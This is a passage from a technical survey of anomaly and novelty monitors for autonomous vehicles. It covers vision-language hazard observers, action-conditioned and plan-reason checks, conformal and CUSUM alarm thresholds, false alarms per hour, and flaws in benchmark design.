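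The detailed prompt listed types of damage and prescribed an output format. A shortened version cut NF4's recall to 5.7%. With a minimal version, the software could not read any of the answers, so the F1 of 0% in that test resulted from a formatting failure and does not measure whether the model recognised the damage.

### The observer's safety goals

Runwal and colleagues also did a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics. The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous safeguards.

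| Hazardous event | Grade | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| The observer triggers the fail-safe needlessly | B | Precision of at least 80%; filtering of brief alarms |
| The observer misses a hazard | D | Recall of at least 90%; a redundant detector |
| The answer comes too late | B | At most 1 second; a timer that monitors the delay |
| Recall collapses with NF4 on video | D | No NF4 for video |

The paper concludes that the system meets its precision goal, with 82.8%, and falls 13 points short of its recall goal, with 77.3%. However, the precision figure comes from NF4 on still images of road damage, while the recall figure comes from BF16 on video. On video, where the observer is meant to work, precision is 37.8%, less than half the goal. To meet both goals on the video test, the model would have to catch 60 of the 66 hazards and flag no more than 15 normal windows, instead of the 84 it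 flagged.

To reduce false alarms, Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several alarms in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, requiring three would cut the false-alarm rate from 47% to 10%, but also cut recall from 77% to 46%. Successive windows share most of their frames, so errors are likely to repeat and both rates would probably fall less. They also propose fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled frames, and state that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it meets the recall goal.

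### Comparing the car's action with the one the scene requires

A strange scene is harmless if the car handles it properly, for example by driving past a printed image of a stop sign. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the scene and the car's action together.

Their monitor works in two stages. In the first, a VLM watches 2.5 seconds of video that end before the outcome and predicts the action $\hat{e}$ that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. In the second, it receives a sentence describing how the car actually moved and compares the two. If $c$ is the class of motion and $\mathcal{M}(\hat{e})$ is the set of motions compatible with the prediction, the verdict is

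$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (anomaly)} & \text{if } c \notin \mathcal{M}(\hat{e}), \\ 0 \text{ (normal)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Required action | Compatible motion |
|---|---|
| Continue | Continued or slowed |
| Slow | Continued or slowed |
| Stop | Stopped or waited |
| Wait | Waited |

In their billboard example, a red octagonal "STOP" symbol appears on a billboard above a motorway. The VLM predicts "continue", on the grounds that a real stop sign would never hang over free-flowing traffic. But the car brakes from about 45 mph to a standstill, so $c$ is "stopped". The set $\mathcal{M}(\text{continue})$ contains only "continued" and "slowed", so the verdict is an anomaly. If the car had ignored the billboard, the verdict would have been normal.

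The same rule would also accept a car that braked sharply from 45 to 15 mph without stopping, because "slowed" is compatible with "continue". Conversely, it accepts a car that keeps its speed when it should slow down. A fifth class of motion, "moved off", is compatible with none of the four actions, so the rule flags every car in that class, whatever the scene.

For the test, Adejumo and colleagues generated 235 clips with Nvidia's Cosmos 3 video model, 110 with a wrong response and 125 with a right one. The VLM was Qwen3.8-27B. The baseline used the same VLM to judge each video in one step, without a separate description of the car's motion.

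| Method | Missed anomalies (of 110) | False alarms (of 125) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, video only | 51 | 9 | 74.5% |
| Two stages, window ends 2.5 seconds before the clip does | 25 | 15 | 83.0% |
| Two stages, window ends at an annotated decision time | 26 | 16 | 82.1% |

The two-stage method halves the misses but raises six more false alarms. The annotated variant, in which people marked the right moment to end each window, did no better, but it is the only one for which the paper reports two kinds of anomaly separately. It caught 65 of 70 needless reactions (recall 0.929) but only 19 of 40 failures to react (recall 0.475), such as driving over a charged fire hose at the scene of a fire. The monitor is therefore much better at recognising that a picture of a hazard is harmless than at recognising a real hazard in an unusual form.

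Most of the errors came from the first stage, where the model predicts an action. When the predicted action was acceptable, the model's comparison was right in 180 of 181 clips. A few lines of code could apply the comparison rule without error. Half of the annotated variant's 42 errors involved one family of scenes with a mural, on which the one-step baseline did better.

With the compatibility rule, the model was also right more often when a sentence described the motion (67 of 80 clips) than when it received raw speeds and headings (54 of 80). The one-step baseline received neither the sentence nor the rule, so the improvement over it cannot be attributed to the two-stage design alone.

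The accuracy is probably too high, because Adejumo and colleagues tried more than 30 wordings of the instruction on these same clips before choosing one that tells the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. Familiar scenes can also inflate a score. A fine-tuned version of the model reached 94% when its training data included other clips of the same scenarios, but about 73% when it did not. SAVANT's fine-tuned model could have had a similar advantage if its training and test images included similar scenes.

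### Checking a plan against its stated reason

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor checks motion that has already happened, by which time the car may have stopped on the motorway. They suggest checking the planned path, which would leave time to prevent this, but have not tested the idea.

Yu and colleagues use a language model to check the plans of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo produces a short written reason along with its planned path for the next 6.4 seconds, and the language model scores how well the two agree. If the text describes a lane change to the left but the path leads into the kerb, the monitor should raise an alarm.

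This works only if the reason is sound, and people judged 50 of 150 reasons unreliable. Most of these described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead when the vehicle was in the next lane. Yu and colleagues removed the unreliable reasons by hand before testing the monitor, but a moving car would have to do this automatically.

Among the other 100 plans, 26 did not match their stated reasons. Claude Opus 5.5, the best-known judge in the test, caught 18 of these mismatches when given only the path's coordinates, but wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching plans. When also given the path's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 matching plans. One plan shows why lane position helps. Its stated reason was to move left around a rubbish bin, but the road curved and the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Relative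 to the lane, the car had moved left as intended, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

The better version also flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, with 18 false alarms on 91 safe ones. It flagged 7 of the 15 unsafe plans in the second set. Some unsafe plans match their stated reasons. If a driving model mistook the printed stop sign for a real one, wrote that it would stop for the sign, and then stopped, its plan would match its reason and the check would not flag it. Catching that case requires comparing the reason with the scene, which Adejumo and colleagues' first stage could do.

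### Social situations and harmless scenes

Some scenes are abnormal because of how people relate to one another. A child running beside a parent and a child running away from one may move at the same speed and look alike. *SENSE-VAD* (Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz, 2026) introduces 108 clips built around such situations, mostly in simulation, and tests 11 video anomaly detection methods on them. The best had an AUROC of only 0.57. Four methods that use language models to reason about the scene scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

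Two methods based on distances between features scored lowest, at 0.37 and 0.38. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary movement in the anomalous clips, but that alone would give a score near 0.5. Differences in the footage may have contributed, since 28 of the 43 normal clips came from a separate dataset.

They also asked a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, four kinds of question about 220 anomalous frames and 80 normal ones. When they asked whether the scene contained anything dangerous or unusual, the model reported a problem in every frame of both kinds. When they asked what the car should do, its answers indicated an anomaly in 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal ones. However, the model received only single frames, and a still picture of a running child may not show whether the child is fleeing or playing.

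*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam et al., 2026) found a similar tendency in real photographs. It tested three small VLMs on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, 445 with a major hazard and 55 without. The models were 88.0% to 89.2% accurate at deciding whether a hazard was present, while always answering "hazard" would have scored 89.0%. In one harmless scene shown in the paper, all three models reported a hazard.

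The paper does not give a false-alarm rate for the 55 harmless scenes, but MiniCPM-V-4.6 described the risk as immediate, or as both immediate and latent, in all 500 images. InternVL3-8B recognised none of the 58 hazards that people had rated as highly severe. A car could not rely on such answers to decide when to brake or how hard. Both studies tested small models, and larger ones may do considerably better.

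### Image quality and delay

Corrupting an image can also change a monitor's answer about the same scene. The evidence from Richards's study of corrupted images is indirect, because the study used CLIP to compare images with sentences instead of asking a model questions. Image compression changed 10.2% of verdicts from "hazard" to "no hazard" and 0.7% in the other direction, so a car that compresses images before sending them to a remote model could miss hazards. Motion blur changed which hazard sentence fitted best in about 69% of images, so a monitor could give the wrong explanation as well as the wrong verdict.

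Image size also affects performance. Brusnicki and colleagues found that most models improved up to a height of 360 pixels and gained little beyond that. In the one-step version of Adejumo and colleagues' test, enlarging the video from 832 by 480 to 1248 by 720 pixels raised accuracy from 61% to 74% on 72 clips, even though enlargement adds no detail. Engineers therefore need to repeat their tests whenever they change the camera settings, the image size or the weight format.

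The delay before an answer varies even more. The last column of the table shows how far a car travels in that time at 30 mph.

| Monitor | Typical time per verdict | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, quick check | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| SAVANT, fine-tuned Qwen | 0.08 s | 1 m |
| Yu and colleagues, Jev 1.14 as judge | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Runwal and colleagues, BF16 | 0.49 s | 6.5 m |
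| Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 3.75 s | 50 m |
| SAVANT, Gemini with optimised prompts | 17.8 s | 239 m |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 30.5 s | 409 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues, annotated variant | 46.9 s | 629 m |

The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs. Sinha and colleagues used an embedded computer and Runwal and colleagues used a desktop graphics card, while the 46.9 seconds comes from a data-centre processor. The observer's real delay is also longer than the time in the table, because it takes one frame a second and a hazard may not appear in its input for up to a second.

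Much of the delay comes from generating long outputs. The small Qwen3.5-4B judge generated about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per plan, most of them intermediate reasoning. It took eight times as long as the much larger DeepSeek model, which generated about 700. SAVANT's fine-tuned model generates two tokens. Jev 1.14 returns only a probability for each possible score, without generating any text.

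Shorter answers can be less accurate. Letting the model reason before answering increased the accuracy of Adejumo and colleagues' one-step baseline from 62% to 75%. In Yu and colleagues' test, Jev caught 23 of the 26 mismatches, two more than Claude Opus 5.5, but it raised 22 false alarms on the 74 matching plans, while Claude Opus 5.5 raised 4.

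## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector's threshold determines how often the car reacts to false alarms. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), people usually choose alarm thresholds by hand. A more systematic procedure needs only normal driving data. Engineers score normal frames held out from training with the finished detector, decide what share of normal frames they can accept as false alarms, and set the threshold so that this share of the held-out scores lies above it. For the daytime object detector, the held-out frames would show clear daytime streets with no fog or deer.

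The held-out frames need to come from different drives than the training frames, which is easy to get wrong. Stocco and colleagues report fitting SelfOracle's threshold to reconstruction errors on the training frames. An autoencoder usually reconstructs those better than new frames, so the threshold tends to be too low. Mao and colleagues split their normal frames into two parts, but shuffled them first. Neighbouring frames from one drive can then land in both parts, and the held-out distances may be smaller than those from a new drive.

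### Quantiles, Gamma curves and p-values

The simplest threshold is an empirical quantile of the scores on held-out normal frames. With 1,000 scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 50th-highest score. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, but 1,000 scores are too few to set a threshold that only one normal frame in 10,000 should exceed.

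A fitted curve can extend beyond the observed scores. Stocco and colleagues assume that the error at each pixel follows a bell curve, in which case the average squared error approximately follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers. In one example, their fit has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a threshold of 0.056 for a false-alarm rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. These thresholds are reliable only if the curve fits well in the far tail, where there are few data to check it. Mao and colleagues also fitted a Gamma distribution, but to distances between representations, where the argument from pixel errors does not apply.

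Stocco and colleagues' results show how much the fit depends on the score. The table gives false-alarm rates in normal driving.

| Score | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Network that predicts the next frame | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepRoad's distances | 5.4% | 4.0% |

At the stricter target, DeepRoad raised four times as many false alarms as intended. The close matches are partly luck, because the curve applies to single frames, while the test used three-second windows of smoothed scores.

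Conformal methods replace the curve with a ranking. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the held-out scores, often called the calibration set, the p-value of a new score $s$ is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the held-out scores at least as high as the new one. If 30 of 1,000 are, then $p = 31/1001 = 0.031$, which raises an alarm at a tolerated rate of 5% but not at 1%. Flagging every frame with $p \leq 0.05$ is the same as flagging every score above the 50th-highest, so the conformal threshold is an empirical quantile. What the method adds is a proof.

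### What the conformal guarantee covers

The proof requires the held-out frames and the new frame to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 50 is 50/1001, just under 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that gave every frame a random score would satisfy it while missing 95% of novel frames.

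Conformal calibration guarantees the false-alarm rate only on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that teams with an "unlucky" set can get systematically wrong rates. With 1,000 independent frames and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With only 100 frames, roughly one set in eleven gives a rate above 8%.

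Finally, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across driving conditions. Suppose that 90% of normal driving is by day, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 10% is by night, with a rate of 32%. The overall rate is 5%, but the detector would be unusable at night. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds only one conformal method for object detection aimed at adverse driving conditions, and that method's published results pool all conditions.

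### Correlated frames and changed conditions

Video frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another. At 10 frames a second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds, perhaps of a single street. They contain far less information than 1,000 frames from different places, and the frames from a new street may all score higher.

One remedy is to rank whole drives instead of frames. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, smooths the scores within each normal run and keeps only the highest. The threshold then limits the share of normal runs that contain any alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with a threshold that varies during a run. Limiting alarms to 5% of normal drives requires at least 19 calibration drives, and a 1% limit requires at least 99, because the smallest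 possible p-value with $n$ calibration drives, $1/(n+1)$, must not exceed the limit.

Ranking whole drives does not help when conditions change between calibration and use. According to the robot study, causes include hardware wear and sensor drift, and the guarantee then no longer strictly holds. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) documents the same kind of failure in a safety mechanism for forecasting models. SelfOracle's threshold had no conformal guarantee, but its results show how large the effect can be. At the 1% target, the VAE's false-alarm rate was 0.2% in normal driving and 5.2% in the safe stretches of drives with changed weather or light.

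Fog also breaks exchangeability, but engineers want the extra alarms it causes. Harmless changes can cause unwanted alarms. For example, a replacement camera with slightly different colours can raise the score of every frame without affecting the object detector.

### False alarms per hour

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 flagged frames an hour in normal driving. At the 90% confidence level that Mao and colleagues give as an example, the detector would flag 3,600.

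If the car responds only after three flagged frames in a row and errors are independent, about 4.5 false alarms an hour remain, since $36{,}000 \times 0.05^3 = 4.5$. But whatever caused a false alarm, such as low sun or an odd billboard, is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. If each falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 1,800 falsely flagged frames form about 180 bursts an hour, and 81% of those bursts last at least three frames, which leaves about 146 alarms an hour. If every burst lasted several seconds, the rule would remove hardly any alarms.

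A driver might accept one false alarm in ten hours. At ten frames per second, that is a false-alarm rate of about one in 360,000 frames, if each alarm comes from a single frame. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires about 360,000 held-out frames, or ten hours of normal driving, and considerably more in practice because the frames are correlated.

The vision-language observer that Runwal and colleagues tested is much further from this target. It starts a new window every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, and flagged 46.7% of the normal ones. At that rate it would raise 840 false alarms an hour. Runwal and colleagues used the model's default threshold of 50% confidence and state that a vehicle would need one calibrated on validation data.

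### When novelty is rare

Precision falls as novelty becomes rarer. If a share $\pi$ of frames is novel, $r$ is the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is novel, and the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a million frames, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, or about 0.2%, are correct.

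For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The severities in Yuhas and Easwaran's braking study imply that braking is worthwhile if more than a quarter of the alarms are correct. Even this looser standard requires a false-alarm rate below about one in 3,500, or roughly ten flagged frames an hour.

The observer's precision on video was 37.8%, but 27% of its test windows contained a hazard. If 1% of windows on the road were hazardous, the same recall of 77.3% and false-alarm rate of 46.7% would give

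$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.773}{0.01 \times 0.773 + 0.99 \times 0.467} = 1.6\%.$$

If 1% of windows contain hazards, meeting Runwal and colleagues' goals of 80% precision and 90% recall would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.23%, or four false alarms an hour.

### Adding up evidence with martingales

Fog lasts for many frames, and a detector can use this to combine weak evidence. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, did so with a martingale, which works like a running bet that the input is not normal. The bettor starts with a stake of 1, and each p-value multiplies it:

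$$M_N = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon - 1}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the multiplier is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 cuts it to 56%. For normal inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Four p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake from 1 to 625. If the p-values are independent, the chance that normal driving ever produces a stake that high is at most 1 in 625. Cai and Koutsoukos average the stake over all values of $\epsilon$ so they don't have to choose one.

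Successive video frames are not independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos note that the stake would then keep growing even on normal input. They tested two detectors that limit this. The SVDD detector, whose network learns to map normal images close to a single point, counts only the most recent 5, 10 or 20 frames. The VAE detector draws several reconstructions of each frame, calculates a p-value for each, and adds up the results over time with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

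$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta).$$

The constant $\delta$ pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is wrong. But all the reconstructions of a frame come from the same image, so a single object that is hard to reconstruct can make all their p-values small together. A speed-limit sign raised the VAE detector's sum this way during one normal drive. The p-values are not independent in either detector, so the 1-in-625 kind of guarantee does not apply. Cai and Koutsoukos instead chose their alarm thresholds by searching for values that would give an average delay below 25 frames.

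Both detectors were tested on simulated emergency braking in CARLA, at 20 frames a second and initial speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 of the 200 drives, rain gradually increased beyond the level in the training data. Both detectors caught all 92 cases, with an average delay of 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, depending on the settings. Part of that delay came from the test itself, because the delay was measured from a point when the rain was only slightly heavier than the training limit.

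False alarms occurred in at most 2 of the 108 normal drives, but the drives may have been short. The normal drive shown in the paper lasts only seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 drives add up to less than 13 minutes, and two false alarms in that time would be about nine an hour. Even the settings with no false alarms are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 an hour.

The SVDD detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame. With 20 reconstructions, the VAE detector took 75 milliseconds on the test computer, which was too slow to keep up with a new frame every 50 milliseconds.

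### Detecting a change in prediction errors

Quickest-change detection starts from the assumption that the data change at an unknown moment, and looks for the rule that notices soonest at a given rate of false alarms. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the errors of a trajectory predictor. Write $f$ for the distribution of errors in familiar scenes and $g$ for the distribution after the change. With each new error $e_t$, CUSUM updates

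$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log \frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Errors typical of familiar scenes lower the sum, and errors typical of unfamiliar ones raise it. Setting $b = |\log \alpha|$ keeps false alarms to at most one every $1/\alpha$ steps on average. The delay is then approximately

$$\frac{|\log \alpha|}{D_{\text{KL}}(g \,\|\, f)},$$

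where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average amount that each error adds to the sum after the change.

For one predictor on ApolloScape, a dataset of city traffic, Guo and colleagues measured this amount as 0.20. With one false alarm per 36,000 steps, $|\log \alpha|$ is 10.5 and the delay is about 52 steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 11 steps, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the rate. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 27 m/s (about 60 mph) would cover 140 metres during the shorter delay and 170 during the longer one.

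Such a detector is better suited to detecting fog than a deer, which may be in view for only two seconds. The alarm comes sooner when the evidence is more distinctive. If each frame added 3 to the sum instead of 0.2, the alarm would come after about four frames.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a predictor's errors switch between a low mode and a high mode even in familiar traffic. Their method estimates the current mode from the latest error and applies that mode's threshold. In simulations where each mode tended to persist, it reduced the average detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. It also raised the average time between false alarms from about 1,200 steps to 2,240, which is still 16 false alarms an hour at ten steps a second.

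The table converts these delays into distance at 27 m/s, assuming ten steps a second for Guo and Su's method. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed needs another 52 metres to stop.

| Detector | Average delay | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Koutsoukos, fastest setting | 12.0 frames | 0.6 s | 16 m |
| Cai and Koutsoukos, slowest setting | 20.9 frames | 1.0 s | 28 m |
| CUSUM with a single error distribution | 18.7 steps | 1.9 s | 50 m |
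| CUSUM with two error modes | 11.2 steps | 1.1 s | 30 m |

The last two rows leave out a further delay, because a prediction error becomes known only after the other vehicle has moved. Guo and colleagues' predictions for nuScenes extend 12 frames ahead, at two labelled frames a second, so the full error is available six seconds later, when the car has travelled another 162 metres. Engineers could instead monitor just the first second of each prediction, but early errors are smaller and may reveal less. Either way, the alarm comes too late to help the road user whose movement was mispredicted, and mainly warns about the predictions that follow.

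A newer method compares whole blocks of errors with familiar ones, so it does not require $g$ to be known. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, report a delay of 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for their 2025 method. The comparison fixes the mean time to a false alarm at "≈ 2" without giving a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 results, there is one false alarm every 100 steps, or 360 an hour at ten steps a second. The reported delay is also hard to reconcile with the method as described, which checks for an alarm only at the end of each 50-step block. A change at the start of a block could not trigger an alarm for about 50 steps, yet the paper defines its delay as a worst-case average.

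### Separate thresholds for night, rain and place

Guo and Su's 2025 paper gives the example of a drive from a busy city centre to an airport. Prediction errors are high among pedestrians and cyclists and low on the motorway, so a single threshold is either too sensitive in the city or too lax on the motorway. The same reasoning applies to night and rain. If a threshold fitted to daytime frames has a false-alarm rate of 5% by day and 50% at night, and a tenth of driving is at night, the overall rate is 9.5%. A separate night threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would bring the overall rate down to 5%.

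The drawback is that the night threshold has to be higher, so a deer whose score would raise an alarm by day may not raise one after dark, when the object detector is also more likely to miss it.

A separate night threshold would be a mistake for the daytime object detector, because Zhang and colleagues found that detectors of this kind do worse at night. Alarms at night are therefore correct, and a threshold fitted to night frames would silence most of them without improving the object detector. A separate threshold is justified only for conditions in which tests with labelled data show that the component works well enough.

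A threshold that adjusts automatically can start to treat a lasting hazard, such as fog, as normal. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes conformal methods that give recent data more weight, which helps to control false alarms when conditions drift. Suppose each frame counts for 0.1% less than the one after it. After 70 seconds of fog at 10 frames a second, foggy frames carry half of the total weight. If they all score higher than clear ones, a threshold set to flag the top 5% of frames by weight now flags only the highest-scoring tenth of the foggy frames. Leaving flagged frames out of the update would prevent this, but the detector would then never adapt to a harmless change such as a new camera.

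Guo and Su's mode estimate carries a similar risk. A very large error is a sign of the high-error mode, so the method compares it with a distribution in which large errors are more likely. Choosing the threshold from a clock, a rain sensor or a map avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on the error. However, Guo and Su found that the number of nearby road users, their speeds and the scene's appearance hardly changed when the errors switched modes, so thresholds based on visible conditions may not match the situations in which a predictor makes large errors.

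Each additional threshold also needs its own calibration data. Day and night, dry and wet, and three types of road make 12 combinations. To limit alarms to 5% of normal drives in each, engineers would need at least 19 drives per combination, or 228 in all.

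## Testing a detector on data that can mislead

A detector's threshold is reliable only in conditions similar to those of the drives used to set it. Engineers therefore have to test the detector on other roads before relying on it, and the choice of test images can change the result as much as the choice of detector. On many published test sets, a detector can score well without recognising anything new. Other test sets contain errors that make good detectors look worse than they are.

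### A test in five steps

For a monitor that checks the daytime object detector, the test could run as follows.

1. Split the recordings by place and by drive, never by frame, so that no street in the test also appears in the training or calibration data. Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should verify a model before it goes into use.
2. Fix the threshold on the calibration drives, along with any prompts, image sizes and rules for combining frames, and change nothing once the test begins.
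3. Test the three kinds of novelty separately, because an average could hide a monitor that catches all the fog and none of the deer. Appearance shifts should include hardware faults, such as a worn camera mounting that vibrates.
4. Include harmless changes that should raise no alarm, such as a new city, a replacement camera or a billboard in an unfamiliar style. A change counts as harmless only if labelled data show that the object detector still works as well as before.
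5. Report false alarms per hour or per kilometre, and misses per encounter, each with a range of uncertainty.

Suppose that 40 hours of normal driving at an average of 30 km/h produce 12 alarms, counting each run of flagged frames as one. The rate is 0.3 an hour, or one every 100 kilometres, with a 95% range of 0.16 to 0.52 an hour if the alarms are independent. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten hours would take 30 hours without an alarm. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 deer, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% range runs from 68% to 99%, and extra frames of the same deer do not narrow it.

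Test data can easily omit harmless changes. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows LiDAR scans of forests in which two standard methods, maximum logit and RbA, labelled ordinary tree trunks as unknown objects. A test confined to city streets might miss these errors.

Some benchmarks also ignore alarms on harmless objects. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComsAmy, a set of road images with unusual objects. Its labelling rules put roadside billboards in a "void" class because they cannot get in the car's way. Alarms on void pixels do not count as false, so a monitor could flag every billboard in the set without lowering its score.

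A low novelty score is no evidence that an input wasn't deliberately crafted to deceive the system. Li and colleagues list robustness to crafted inputs as an open research direction.

### Telling two datasets apart

Runwal and colleagues trained a detector called FCDD, which marks unusual pixels, on 2,598 images of clean roads and 28,788 of damaged ones. It separated the two groups in the test images with an AUROC of about 1.0. But all the clean roads came from Cityscapes, and all the damaged ones came from RDD2022, which was collected in six countries with different cameras. FCDD could get a perfect score by telling the datasets apart, perhaps by colour, sharpness or viewing angle, without recognising any cracks. Runwal and colleagues call the result an artefact of the difference between the datasets. They also found that FCDD raised false alarms on lane markings.

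A simple control would add undamaged roads photographed by the RDD2022 cameras. If the detector flags those as well, it is reacting to the source of the image. Damaged roads photographed by the Cityscapes cameras would show whether the detector flags damage without a change of source.

The same problem may affect one of the better results for image encoders, an AUROC of 0.95 for Grounding DINO with a flow. Keser and colleagues obtained it in a test on real road hazards, with normal images from Cityscapes and hazards from SegmentMeIfYouCan, so it may partly reflect differences between the two collections. Their tests on ACDC, a bad-weather dataset, are better designed because the normal images are clear-weather pictures from ACDC itself.

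Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, show how hard detection can be when normal and unknown images share a source. They searched the ImageNet validation set for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes and were included because of labelling errors. Experts checked each candidate, leaving 655 images. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51%. Under either definition of FPR95, this means that a detector that gets 95% of one group right gets at least half of the other wrong. For the best supervised methods, FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, an earlier test set built to be free of known objects.

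The shared source probably explains only part of the difficulty. These images had fooled the original annotators, so many must closely resemble a known class.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Genilotti and colleagues report F1 scores as well as the AUROC and average precision figures given earlier. With the DeiT-Small encoder, FastFlow scored 0.97 at deciding whether a frame contained an anomaly, and Dinomaly 0.94. Each score uses the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set itself. This is common practice in visual anomaly detection, but a car cannot choose its threshold that way because the frames it sees while driving have no labels.

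The difference can be large. In a hypothetical example, a test contains 600 normal frames and 100 with an anomaly. The test road is slightly brighter than the calibration roads, which raises every novelty score by the same amount.

| Threshold | Anomalous frames flagged (of 100) | Normal frames flagged (of 600) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set beforehand on calibration drives | 95 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Chosen for the best F1 on the test | 93 | 5 | 0.94 |

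The detector and its scores are the same in both rows. The higher threshold in the second row cancels the effect of the brighter road, but the car could not have set it without labels. AUROC does not reveal the problem either, because it depends only on the ranking of the scores.

FPR95 also uses a threshold set from the test data, under both definitions. It is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it does not predict how often a threshold fixed in advance will fail. Estimating that requires reporting the false-alarm and miss rates at the fixed threshold.

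Using the test data to choose anything else has a similar effect. For example, Adejumo and colleagues tried more than 30 instructions on their clips, and Greer and Trivedi tuned distance limits for each set of images.

### Many frames from few scenes

The 1,850 AnoVox frames in Genilotti and colleagues' comparison come from only ten scenes, or 185 frames per scene on average. If results within a scene have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames in groups of $m$ give about as precise an average as

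$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,850 frames are worth about 20. A measured false-alarm rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 points that a calculation based on 1,850 independent frames would give.

Engineers can estimate the uncertainty without knowing $\rho$ by resampling whole scenes. They draw ten scenes at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculate the false-alarm rate. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the uncertainty range. With so few scenes the estimate is rough, and recording more frames of the same streets would hardly help.

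### Pasted objects and crowded test sets

Objects pasted into images can be easier to detect than real ones. Xia and colleagues list official test results for Fishyscapes, which has one set of images with pasted objects and another with real obstacles.

| Method | Average precision, pasted objects | Average precision, real obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 92.4 | 44.2 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 | 46.0 |
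| RPL+CoroCL | 96.0 | 55.4 |

The gap arises partly because the real obstacles are small. All three methods also trained on pasted objects, so they may recognise the signs of pasting.

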